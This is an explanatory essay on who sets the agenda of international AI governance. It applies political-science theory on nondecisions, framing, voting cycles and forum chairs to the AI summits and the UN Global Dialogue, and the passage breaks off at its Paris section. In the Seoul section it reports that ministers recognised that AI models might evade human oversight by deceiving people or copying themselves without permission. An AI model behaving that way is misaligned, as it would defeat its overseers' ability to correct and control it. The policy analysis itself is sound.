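# Who Controls the Agenda of International AI Governance, and Why It Matters

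## What does it mean to control an international agenda?

International AI governance consists of the declarations, principles, treaties and regular meetings through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. No single organisation runs it. Governments discuss AI in many places at once, and before each meeting someone has to decide which parts of the subject it will cover.

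Two meetings show how different the choice can be. In November 2023 the United Kingdom brought a small number of countries, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park to discuss the safety of *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In July 2026 the United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state. When the UN asked beforehand what the Dialogue should focus on, governments' first priority was *capacity-building*, which means helping countries that lack the computing power, skills or institutions to use and govern AI. No other group of respondents put capacity-building first, and most put safety first, according to the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026).

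A government could want both, but a two-day meeting cannot cover everything, and whoever chooses its subjects shapes the result before bargaining starts. The guest lists also differed. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, gives a limit of around 100 people, while the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reports delegations from 163 countries in Geneva. So the subjects may have differed partly because different people were there to ask for them.

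### From a problem to a sentence in a text

A *forum* is any standing body or meeting series where governments discuss AI. Its *agenda* is the set of subjects it takes up for discussion or decision, along with their wording and order. *Agenda control* is the ability to put a subject on the agenda, keep it off, or set its wording and place in the order.

When people say a problem is "on the agenda," they can mean four different things. The problem may have the attention of ministers, journalists and researchers. A forum may have put it on its formal agenda, which gives delegates a slot to discuss it. Someone may have framed it, describing it in a way that makes some remedies look natural and others odd. Or governments may have included it in a text they adopted. A problem can pass one of these steps and fail at another, and the order is not fixed. Problems are often framed as they gain attention,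 and the framing sometimes determines whether a forum will discuss them at all.

Research on the United States shows that an issue can get attention without gaining much influence. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), a dissertation on the early years of American AI policy, examined federal documents, media coverage and social media posts. It found that policymakers gave the social and ethical side of AI a good deal of attention, but treated it somewhat superficially and folded it into worries about economic innovation and competition with other powers. Counting mentions would therefore have overstated the influence of ethics on policy.

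Adopted texts vary in weight too. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agreed a declaration, which means their governments put their names to its wording. The Dialogue in Geneva instead produced a summary in which its two co-chairs, both diplomats, reported what they had heard. The *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, published by the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs thought they had observed.

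### Choosing the alternatives

The idea that choosing the subject of debate is a form of power comes from the study of American politics. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of *The Semi-Sovereign People*, Schattschneider (1960) imagines a line that divides a population into two camps over some question. If the line is redrawn for a different question, friends become enemies, the majority changes, and so does the winner. Since a population cannot fight along both lines at full strength, conflicts compete with each other, and the contest that matters most may be the one over where to draw the line. This reasoning leads to his best-known claim, that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power".

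The argument applies fairly well to AI. If the subject is the safety of frontier models, the divide is between the few countries whose companies build them and everyone else, and the natural demand is for restraint. If the subject is capacity-building, the divide is between states with computing power and states without it, and the natural demand is for sharing. A poor country with no AI laboratory has little to offer in talks about testing frontier models but is one of the main parties in talks about access.

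The UN consultation contained a mild instance of the same thing. Respondents could pick at most four priorities from a fixed list, according to the question reproduced in the OECD's reply (OECD, 2026). The General Assembly had drawn up the list months earlier in resolution 79/325, which created the Dialogue. Governments that put capacity-building first were therefore choosing among subjects the Assembly had already selected. It would be a stretch to say that anyone forced the list on them, since the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, but no respondent could pick a subject that the resolution had left out.

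Schattschneider also thought that institutions do this sorting all the time, whether or not anyone intends it. Every organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others, a tendency he called the "mobilization of bias". The surest way to stop a conflict from growing is to provide no arena for it, or no public body with the power to act on it. Internationally, a subject outside every forum's mandate has no place to be taken up, however many people care about it.

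### Two faces of power

Three years later, two political scientists at Bryn Mawr College turned this into a criticism of their own field. Researchers who wanted to know who ran an American town had been studying its decisions, looking at who proposed what, who objected and who won. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that this method captured only one "face" of power, which appears when people openly contest a decision. The other appears when influential people keep a matter from ever reaching the point of decision. They called this *nondecision-making* and described it as "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues" by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

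A nondecision differs from a refusal because the grievance never becomes an issue. A council that debates a proposal and votes it down has made a decision that anyone can look up.

Their example comes from an earlier study of a small town that its researchers called Springdale. The school administrators there had real complaints, but they kept quiet because they knew that the town's leaders held rural values and were mostly not professionals, and that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote. Nobody ruled against them, so the minutes contain no record of a defeat.

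The unanimous vote matters here because many international forums work in much the same way. Under the *consensus rule*, a forum adopts a text only if no participating state objects, so a delegation that expects an objection has good reason to do what the school administrators did. This benefits whoever prefers the *status quo*, meaning what continues to hold if governments agree on nothing. *Gatekeeping* means keeping a subject off the agenda so that the status quo continues.

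Bachrach and Baratz define power more narrowly than most people who cite them. A has power over B only if the two want different things and B gives way for fear of losing something it values more. If B complies because it finds the demand reasonable by its own standards, they call it authority. If B changes course without any threat, for instance out of esteem for A, they call it influence. By this standard, a summit host who chooses the topic may exercise no power, since hosts rarely threaten their guests and most guests presumably accept that a host may choose. "Agenda control" is a looser term that covers power, authority and influence.

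They also borrowed a warning from the political theorist Carl Friedrich about "anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only bills it will like can get every one of them passed, but that doesn't show he is powerful. The same goes for a summit host or the chair of a negotiation. If governments accept every item the chair proposes, the chair may be steering them, or may have deliberately proposed only items they would accept.

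### Can anyone observe a nondecision?

Bachrach and Baratz argued that researchers can study a nondecision even though they cannot observe it. In their view, researchers can observe the latent issue, meaning the grievance people actually have, and the rules and habits that stand in its way, and then study how those rules and habits affect it. They anticipated the objection that a nondecision is a nonevent, which nobody can observe, and that a researcher who may count silence as evidence can find hidden power wherever a favourite subject is missing.

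Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that nobody had made the concept of nondecisions into a useful analytic tool, and that the ordinary study of decisions could do whatever it did. His more telling point was that the term conflated two situations, one in which somebody covertly keeps an issue off the agenda and one in which the general bias of a system does so with no one in particular responsible. The difference matters when asking *who* controls an agenda, because in the second situation the answer may be nobody.

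Bachrach and Baratz pointed towards a partial way out at the end of their paper. Now and then, somebody insists on raising an issue that had stayed off the agenda. They expected defenders of the existing order to respond by using openly, and on purpose, the methods that had previously worked in silence. This makes those methods observable. In international talks, the evidence might be a proposal that one delegation made and others blocked, or a paragraph that was in one draft and not in the next.

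Sometimes those who control an agenda say publicly what they are leaving off it. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government said the event would not focus on misinformation, bias and discrimination, or the potential for mass automation. Its reason, which is open to dispute, was that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with these subjects.

Tracing blocked proposals still undercounts cases of agenda control, because it misses every case like Springdale, where people foresee defeat and never propose anything. It can also overcount them, since a proposal may fail because most governments thought it a bad one. A blocked proposal is good evidence that somebody kept a subject off the agenda, but much weaker evidence of whether the subject deserved to be there.

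### Framing

Once a subject is on the agenda, somebody still has to describe it. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the definition that most later work starts from. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular view of it. A full frame defines a problem, identifies its cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War, which treated civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and support for the other side as the remedy.

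To show that this matters, Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Some 72 per cent chose the certain option. The researchers then described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain option when it was described this way, although 400 deaths out of 600 still means 200 people saved.

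This is limited evidence about negotiations, because the subjects were answering a hypothetical question, while a diplomat works from instructions and has colleagues checking the wording. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text does not guarantee any effect on readers who already hold firm ideas. Omission is probably the more important mechanism in negotiations, and framing by omission is nearly the same thing as choosing the alternatives. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Entman noted, American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time first, and hardly anyone mentioned a negotiated settlement between Iraq and Kuwait. Critics who favoured a settlement were outside the accepted debate, so they got little coverage and won few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to widen the debate.

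Wide availability of AI has been presented both as a danger and as a remedy, and a delegate who accepts either description has gone some way towards accepting a policy. In its introduction to the Bletchley summit, the UK government warned that powerful models could by default become available to a wide range of actors, including some who wish others harm. When the United Nations proposed themes for its Dialogue, it listed open-source software and open AI models under bridging AI divides, alongside access to high-performance computing.

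A single word can also control what is on the agenda. In July 2023 four AI companies launched an industry body and defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the phrase "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation and attention. His criticism holds for the companies' definition, since no model already on sale could ever meet it. The UK government's definition for the summit used "match or exceed", which includes today's best models.

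### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Much of the argument over the AI agenda sets catastrophic risks against present harms. *Catastrophic risks* are possible large-scale disasters from AI, including misuse that kills many people and loss of human control over advanced systems, the two categories the UK government chose for Bletchley. *Present harms* are damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, deepfake abuse, surveillance, job loss and environmental cost. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from welfare systems. Australia had to cancel 400,000 debts that its automated "Robodebt" scheme had wrongly issued to benefit claimants. In the Netherlands, an algorithm led to wrongful demands that families repay child benefits, which pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty.

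The groups are not cleanly separated. The UK government listed cyberattacks under misuse, as a possible source of loss of life, but criminals already use AI to break into real systems. A cyberattack is a present harm when it empties a company's accounts and part of a catastrophic risk when the target could be a power grid. Mass automation is also hard to classify. It largely hasn't happened yet and would be enormous if it did, but the UK government grouped it with bias and misinformation.

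The labels themselves frame the debate. The UK government said that the risks it had chosen called for an "urgent" conversation, while *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the summit as bringing "long-term" risks to the fore. Capacity-building, the subject that governments put first in 2026, is neither a catastrophic risk nor a present harm, so a debate about which of the two deserves priority leaves it out.

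### Where governments discuss AI

AI governance has no central institution like the World Trade Organization in trade. Tallberg and colleagues describe it as a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no clear hierarchy. Some forums are open to nearly every state, while others are what *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, calls "clubs", which can often move faster because their members are already somewhat aligned. This overlap allows *forum-shopping*, which means taking an issue to the forum whose members, rules or mandate favour one's own position.

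| Forum | Founded | Members | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 2023 | Governments the host invites | No vote; each government chooses whether to join the declaration |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 (first session 2026) | All UN member states | No vote on the outcome; the co-chairs write a summary |
| UNESCO | 1945 | Nearly all states | Simple majority for recommendations, two-thirds for conventions |
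| OECD | 1961 | Mostly high-income democracies | Mutual agreement; an abstention does not block |
| Council of Europe | 1949 | 46 European states | Two-thirds majority of ministers for treaties |
| G7 | 1975 | Seven large advanced economies, with the EU taking part | Consensus |
| G20 | 1999 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus |

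## How can deciding what is discussed change what is decided?

Governments seldom vote when they meet to discuss AI. But the theory of agenda control grew out of the study of voting, because votes have fixed rules and clear results, which make it easy to see how changing the order of business affects the outcome.

### The order of the votes

Suppose three delegations must choose one subject for the coming year's talks: the safety of frontier AI, access to computing power, or human rights. Delegation A ranks safety first, then access, then rights. Delegation B ranks access first, then rights, then safety. Delegation C ranks rights first, then safety, then access. They decide by majority vote between two subjects at a time.

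In a vote between safety and access, safety wins with the votes of A and C. Access beats rights with the votes of A and B, and rights beats safety with the votes of B and C. Each subject loses to one of the others, so there is no answer to which one the majority wants.

When there are three subjects, the chair can hold a vote between two and then put the winner against the third. The chair may be able to get any result by choosing which subject to hold back for the second vote.

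| First vote | Winner then meets | Result if delegations simply vote for what they prefer | Result if delegations look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access or rights | Safety | Safety | Rights |
| Rights or safety | Access | Access | Safety |
| Safety or access | Rights | Rights | Access |

The last column assumes that delegates look ahead, as they usually can. If they vote first between safety and access, and then between the winner and rights, they can work out that safety would lose the final vote and access would win it. The first vote is therefore a choice between rights and access. A likes rights least, so it votes for access over safety, its favourite, and access wins. A chair can still get any of the three subjects chosen when delegates look ahead, but each requires a different order than it would if they did not, so a chair who misjudges them gets the wrong subject.

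All of this depends on the preferences forming a circle. If C swapped its second and third choices, access would beat both of the others and win in any order. The American political scientist William Riker based a critique of democratic theory on the premise that such paradoxes are frequent and unavoidable. The main reply is that they are not, and Ingham (2013) credits Gerry Mackie with developing it in most detail. Another common reply is that discussion can prevent them from arising or persisting. The UN consultation on AI cannot show whether governments' preferences form a circle, because it asked them for up to four priorities, not a full ranking.

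Some evidence comes from a real committee. Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft its members should have, and of which types. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about the remaining options and planned to choose by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They described the episode in 1977 and reported follow-up experiments in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They concluded that, in some circumstances, someone who sets the agenda can apparently determine what the group decides without any other power over it.

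They added that nobody yet knew how wide that range of circumstances was, or exactly which principles explained the influence. The club was also close to an ideal case for steering a group's decision. Its members had hundreds of options and one meeting, so they needed a way to break the choice into smaller ones, and whoever supplied it had a good deal of influence. Diplomats face at least as much complexity, but they can usually consult their governments and return to a subject at a later meeting.

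### From any text to any other

An agenda-setter has more influence over the outcome when a text settles two questions instead of one. If delegations disagree only about how strict the rules on AI should be, and each prefers texts closer to its own position, the middle delegation's position beats every alternative, whatever the order of votes. But most texts settle more than one question. A text that sets both the strictness of the rules and the money that rich countries give to capacity-building can be shown as a point on a map, with stricter rules further north and more money further east. Each delegation has a favourite point and prefers whichever of two texts is nearer to it.

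On such a map there is almost never a text that can survive every challenge. According to *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), a text is unbeatable only if it lies on every line that leaves no more than half of the delegations on either side. When three delegations have favourite points that form a triangle, these lines include the triangle's three sides, which have no point in common, so for any text, some majority prefers another.

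McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that when every text can be beaten by another, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any text to any other, however extreme. Someone who controls the proposals can therefore start from the status quo and finish at any text they choose, even if there is another text that every delegation prefers. This proof covered voters who judge texts by distance alone, as in the map. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended it to a much wider range of preferences.

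The theorem's assumptions favor the agenda-setter, who knows what every delegation wants and can introduce any number of proposals, each as different from the last as necessary. The delegations are assumed to always vote for whichever text they prefer, even if the difference is tiny, without considering where the sequence of votes is leading.

Feld and colleagues found that even an agenda-setter with all these advantages would have trouble using them. They used the size of the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches all the dividing lines, to measure how far the delegations are from having an unbeatable text. When the yolk is small, it is easy to move a group towards the centre of its members' opinions and hard to move it away. Reaching an extreme text takes a long chain of votes on proposals that swing back and forth across the map, which a committee would probably notice. The agenda-setter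 also has fewer outcomes to choose from if the delegations see the whole agenda before they start and vote with the later votes in mind.

A common rule of procedure restricts the agenda-setter even more. English-speaking parliaments normally put the status quo last, so the proposal that survives the earlier votes must still beat it. Only a proposal that a majority prefers to the status quo can pass, however the earlier votes are ordered. The agenda-setter can do no better than pick their favorite among such proposals and put it to a single vote.

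### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) had already analyzed that single vote in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They were thinking of American school boards and similar bodies, which draw up a budget and ask residents to approve it. Residents who want a smaller budget cannot propose one. They can only choose between the board's figure and whatever the law sets if they reject it, which might be last year's spending or nothing at all.

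The same reasoning works for three members of a forum discussing how strictly to regulate AI. Suppose they prefer levels of 10, 30 and 80 on a scale where 0, the status quo, means no international rules. Each member accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its preferred level as the status quo is. The member at 10 will accept anything up to 20, which is as far from 10 as 0 is, and the member at 30 will accept anything up to 60. In general, if the status quo is q, a member whose preferred level is v accepts anything between q and 2v − q.

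Suppose only the member at 80 can make a proposal. Under majority rule it needs one more vote, and the member at 30 will accept a higher number than the member at 10 would, so it proposes 60. Under the consensus rule it needs both other members' votes and can get only 20. Under majority rule, the result would be 30 if the member at 30 made the proposal, and 10 if the member at 10 did. So the same three members, with the same opinions and voting rule, can reach 10, 30 or 60 depending on who makes the proposal. The consensus rule narrows the range to between 10 and 20.

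If someone keeps the item off the agenda, the result is 0. All three members want some regulation, but the member at 10 would much rather have 0 than 60. If it expects the member at 80 to write the proposal and a majority to decide, it has good reason to prevent the discussion. A government that blocks a subject may therefore be avoiding one likely proposal, and its refusal is poor evidence that it opposes all action. Under the consensus rule, a government has less to fear from a discussion because it can still refuse the text.

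Romer and Rosenthal's most surprising finding was that a worse status quo lets the proposer get more of what it wants. Suppose conditions deteriorate to −20, perhaps because governments begin to scrap existing protections to attract AI companies. The member at 10 will now accept anything up to 40, and the member at 30 anything up to 80. The proposer gets its full 80 under majority rule and 40 under consensus, although nobody's preferences have changed. If conditions improve instead, the proposer gets less.

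| Status quo | Most the member at 10 accepts | Most the member at 30 accepts | Proposer at 80 gets by majority | Proposer at 80 gets by consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 (no change) |
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| −20 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Their example was a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and can ask residents to approve a sum of money. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that residents will accept. In an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the condition of the old one.

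Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test. School districts in Oregon could spend a certain amount without voter approval, and the law based that amount on what each district had spent in 1916. If voters rejected its budget, a district that had spent little in 1916 could therefore spend almost nothing that year. The model predicts that, other things being equal, those districts would have larger budgets than districts that could spend more without a vote. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the test when they published.

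The law fixes the fallback in Oregon, but in AI governance the fallback depends on what companies, armies and national regulators will do if governments agree on nothing, and people disagree sharply about that. Beliefs about the status quo are therefore a source of bargaining power, and even a wrong forecast of what happens without an agreement can change the agreement. If the member at 10 believes the status quo is −20 when it is really 0, it will accept a text at 40 and end up further from what it wanted than if it had refused. If it believes the status quo is 0 when it is really −20, it will reject texts that would have helped it.

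### The power of the chair

Romer and Rosenthal mentioned one reason governments might let someone control an agenda. A single proposer always produces a decision, whereas open majority voting can cycle among options without settling on one. Jonas Tallberg, one of the scholars who describe AI governance as a regime complex, built a theory of chairs in international negotiations on a similar idea.

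Talks among many governments run into three problems that no participant can fix alone. The agenda may have too many subjects or keep changing. Governments also hide the limit of what they would accept, because revealing it invites the others to push them there, so talks can collapse even when a deal existed that everyone would have taken. And a group that deals with outsiders needs someone to speak for it. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argued that governments respond by giving chairs three jobs, which he called agenda management, brokerage and representation.

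Chairs have advantages that the other participants lack. Governments tell the chair in private what they could accept, so the chair often has the best picture of where a deal might lie. The chair can also draw on a secretariat that knows the subject and the rules of procedure better than most delegations do. The chair's control over procedure is more visible. Chairs influence how often the parties meet, whether they meet all together or in small groups, and whether they work from competing proposals or a single draft. They also decide who speaks and when a discussion is over, and they summarise what the meeting concluded.

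The advantages that let chairs help everyone also let them pursue their own interests. Usually there are several possible compromises, and the chair can steer towards the one it likes best. In the three-member example, with the status quo at 0, all three members would accept any text between 10 and 20 under the consensus rule. A chair that favours strict rules can guide them to 20, one that favours light rules can guide them to 10, and either can truthfully report that it brokered a consensus. Majority rule would give the chair far more room, since two of the three members would accept anything up to 60. This is why Tallberg expects chairs to have more influence over who gains under majority rule than under consensus.

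He also expects the way governments choose their chairs to matter. When the post rotates, each government tolerates some self-interest in the others because its own turn will come. When governments elect a chair from among themselves, they worry more about control, so they tend to pick someone from a country with moderate or weak views, limit the term, or appoint two co-chairs who can watch each other. The UN Dialogue in Geneva had two co-chairs. A chair from an international organisation is less likely to favour one country but will probably favour the organisation's own ideals.

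The European Union's member states take turns at the presidency of the Council, where their ministers meet. In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, Tallberg concluded that presidencies steered outcomes in their own favour. Many scholars of the EU had doubted that chairs had real influence, because presidencies have no formal right to initiate proposals, unexpected events fill up their agendas, and everyone expects them to be neutral. A former head of the Council's legal service described the job as a responsibility without power. Tallberg reconstructed six negotiations held between 1999 and 2002 under German, Finnish, French, Swedish and Danish presidencies, and asked whether each would probably have reached the same result with a country with different preferences in the chair. A review of security, trade and UN environmental talks suggested to him that the EU was not a special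 case.

He chose cases in which the presidency's preferences lay at one end of the range, because influence is hard to detect when the chair wants roughly what everyone else does. These cases are a demanding test, since extreme preferences are the hardest to satisfy. However, they show what a determined presidency can do and are much weaker evidence of how often presidencies try.

Other governments may tolerate only some uses of a presidency's control over the agenda. Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, separated a presidency's power over the schedule from its power over the proposals. When a presidency gives more time to subjects it cares about, everyone still benefits from an orderly agenda and nobody loses much. Other governments do lose something definite if it uses its control of the draft to tilt the result, and they then have strong reason to fall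 back on the formal rules. He judged that the evidence clearly shows presidencies using both powers, at least to some extent, but that it is still unclear how large or frequent the effects are.

The reasoning about schedules applies better to a body that meets all year and will eventually reach every subject than to a two-day AI summit. When governments disagree about which risks deserve time at a summit, and the next one is a year or so away and may have a different host, much of their disagreement is about the schedule itself.

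Tallberg also described a rival to his own theory, in which chairs get their influence from trust. On this view, governments listen to chairs because they accept the office as legitimate and expect its holder to be impartial, and a chair who visibly exploits the post loses that influence. Lord Gladwyn, who represented Britain at the United Nations in the early 1950s, thought that a nervous chairman was painful to watch but that "a bullying type may provoke a riot". Tallberg's theory predicts that chairs should have most influence where they have the most information and the loosest rules, while the rival predicts that their influence should depend on how persuasive and fair they seem. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because a self-interested chair who expects to need the others' trust later will behave much like an impartial one.

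How much a chair can achieve depends partly on the subject. Blavoukos, Bourantonis and Tsakonas (2006), in *Parameters of the Chairmanship's Effectiveness*, studied the presidency of the UN Security Council. They relied on the testimony of former presidents because the official records cover only the formal proceedings. They expected chairs to achieve less when the major powers are hostile to each other, when a subject matters a great deal to some participants, and when the sides disagree about which direction to move from the status quo. On that reasoning, a chair should achieve more on technical standards for AI than on military uses or limits on the most advanced models, where the United States and China are rivals.

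### Where agenda control should be weak

The proposer at 80 got 60 under majority rule only because nobody else could propose anything. If any member may amend the text, the member at 10 can offer 30 instead of 60 and win the support of the member at 30. That text then beats the status quo with the votes of the members at 30 and 80. Free amendment therefore brings the result back to the middle member's position, whoever wrote the first draft. In consensus talks, however, a text is hard to amend late in the process if one objection is enough to keep the old wording. A government that wants to change a draft has to do it early, which favours delegations large enough to follow the drafting from the start.

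An easy exit weakens the proposer in another way. Suppose the member at 30 could get a level of 20 from a different forum. It would then refuse anything above 40, so the proposer would have to settle for 40 instead of 60. Forum-shopping works like an improvement in the status quo for members with an alternative. A state that belongs only to the universal forums gains little from it, so the overlap between institutions that frees a G7 member from an unwelcome agenda may leave a smaller country still facing that agenda.

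The model applies less clearly to non-binding texts. The member at 10 might sign up to 60 and carry on as before, because the text commits it to nothing. The proposer then gets agreement more easily than the model predicts, but changes very little in practice. Control over the wording of a declaration should matter mostly where later decisions build on that wording, for instance if it becomes the starting draft for a treaty or the mandate of a new body.

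### Talks without votes

Several of these assumptions fail in AI diplomacy. The models assume that participants know what they want, but a government new to the subject may still be deciding whether it cares more about safety testing or access to chips. Such a government is harder to outmanoeuvre because nobody can predict its vote, but easier to influence by describing the choice in a particular way. The models also assume that the proposer knows everyone's limits, which governments have reasons to hide.

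The bigger difference is that the summits and the UN Dialogue settle almost nothing by voting. They don't hold a series of votes between pairs of subjects, so the cycle among safety, access and rights has no direct equivalent there. Subjects still compete for limited time, so the order in which a meeting takes them can determine which ones delegates discuss properly and which ones they hurry through at the end.

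The take-it-or-leave-it model fits AI summits better, because each government decides for itself whether to join the declaration, and neither a majority nor full consensus is needed. In the example with the status quo at 0, a text at 20 keeps all three members, a text at 60 loses the member at 10, and a text at 80 leaves the proposer alone. Whoever drafts the declaration can choose how many signatures to give up for stronger wording. Summit hosts act much like Tallberg's chairs, but they also choose the guests, a power those chairs mostly lack. If the host leaves out the member at 10, the remaining two can reach full consensus on 60. Limiting invitations can thus have the same effect as changing the voting rule, and the declaration will still be unanimous.

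The UN Dialogue requires even less agreement. Its co-chairs write their own summary, which no delegation has to accept, so the limit of 2v − q does not apply to the co-chairs. Governments that remember the discussion differently are free to disregard the summary, since they never agreed to it.

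## Who chose the subjects of the AI summits?

The AI summits have no charter, permanent staff or fixed membership, so the host government makes decisions that the members of an older body would make together or inherit from its rules. It names the summit, announces its purpose, divides it into sessions or tracks and decides whom to invite. It also normally leads the drafting of the text that governments are asked to join.

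Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) write in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the host sets the agenda and that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host country's own priorities. Their account is close to first-hand. One of them, Henry de Zoete, led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit and negotiated on the government's behalf before the Seoul summit, and organisers of earlier summits attended the workshop on which the paper draws. They also think the arrangement should change, so their description of its drawbacks is partly advocacy.

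| Summit | Host | Text | Countries that joined | African countries among them | US joined | UK joined | China joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Declaration | 28 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Leaders' declaration | 10 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Ministers' statement | 27 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
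| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement | 58 | 7 | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Declaration | 90 | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These figures leave out the European Union, which joined every text, and other international organisations. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration a year late, in October 2024.

### Bletchley Park

Britain might have held a very different summit if it had followed a 2018 suggestion from a House of Lords committee to convene governments in London by the end of 2019 to discuss the ethical use of AI. The committee thought the technology's real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" than superintelligent machines, and it worried about biased algorithms, privacy and the dominance of a few large companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how official concern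 shifted. The government's 2021 strategy still focused on bias, opaque systems and disruption to jobs, but after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, concern grew that a light-touch approach would not be enough.

They add that Britain lacks America's influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. It could, however, call a meeting. The summit that opened in November 2023 had roughly the format the Lords had proposed but nearly the opposite subject.

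The UK government set that subject in its scope paper. The paper left bias, misinformation and mass automation to existing forums to avoid duplicating their efforts, and mentioned work on other harms at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima Process. This was gatekeeping, but the government did it openly and gave a reason. Most of these forums, however, had restricted membership. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the only African countries at Bletchley, do not belong to the OECD, the Council of Europe or the G7, so the advice to raise discrimination there was of little use to them.

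All 28 countries could join the general declaration, but on the second day a smaller group met to discuss testing AI models. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement as chair of that session, lists the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, along with ten firms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The group did not include China, India, Brazil or any African state.

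Some of the subjects that Britain had excluded came up anyway. A week before the summit, the UK government (2023) published a discussion paper that covered social harms as well as misuse and loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* lists first-day roundtables on misuse, loss of control and unpredictable leaps in what models can do. Reporting afterwards as chair, the government called these three risks particularly pressing but also recorded substantive discussion of AI's wider effects on society.

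In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, governments agreed that fairness, bias, privacy and human rights needed attention and called all of these issues critically important, but the joint work they planned was on frontier safety. Their "agenda for addressing frontier AI risk" had two items: building a shared scientific understanding of safety risks, and developing national policies based on those risks.

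Before the summit began, more than a hundred civil-society organisations, including trade unions, signed an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak calling the event a missed opportunity. They complained that it was closed to the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that it focused on remote dangers while AI was already causing harm.

The government had also adopted the industry's word "frontier". In September 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. This is weak evidence that the companies chose the agenda, because officials had their own reasons to worry about advanced models and wrote a definition that covered existing ones. But it does show that policymakers can adopt terms from the people their policies concern.

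### Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit six months later, and "safety" was dropped from the name. The programme for the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the UK government, gave ministers one session on safety and another on "sustainability and resilience", which covered energy, jobs, misinformation and bias. Misinformation and bias were two of the three subjects that Britain had left to other forums in November. The third, mass automation, came up under jobs. A British minister co-chaired the discussion.

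A place on the summit agenda did not guarantee a mention in the final texts. The three texts agreed in Seoul, which appear together in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. The ministers' statement covers energy use and retraining but does not mention misinformation or bias.

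Its section on safety is the longest, and in places more specific than anything from Bletchley. Ministers recognised that a model might help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. In this case, a broader programme did not make the language on the gravest risks vaguer. It may have helped that one of the two chairs had hosted Bletchley.

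The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministers' statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of signatories. The leaders' declaration came from the same ten countries and the EU that had met on Bletchley's second day, so China had no opportunity to refuse it. These eleven parties promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in future conversations, which at least acknowledged the problem of narrow participation.

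### Paris

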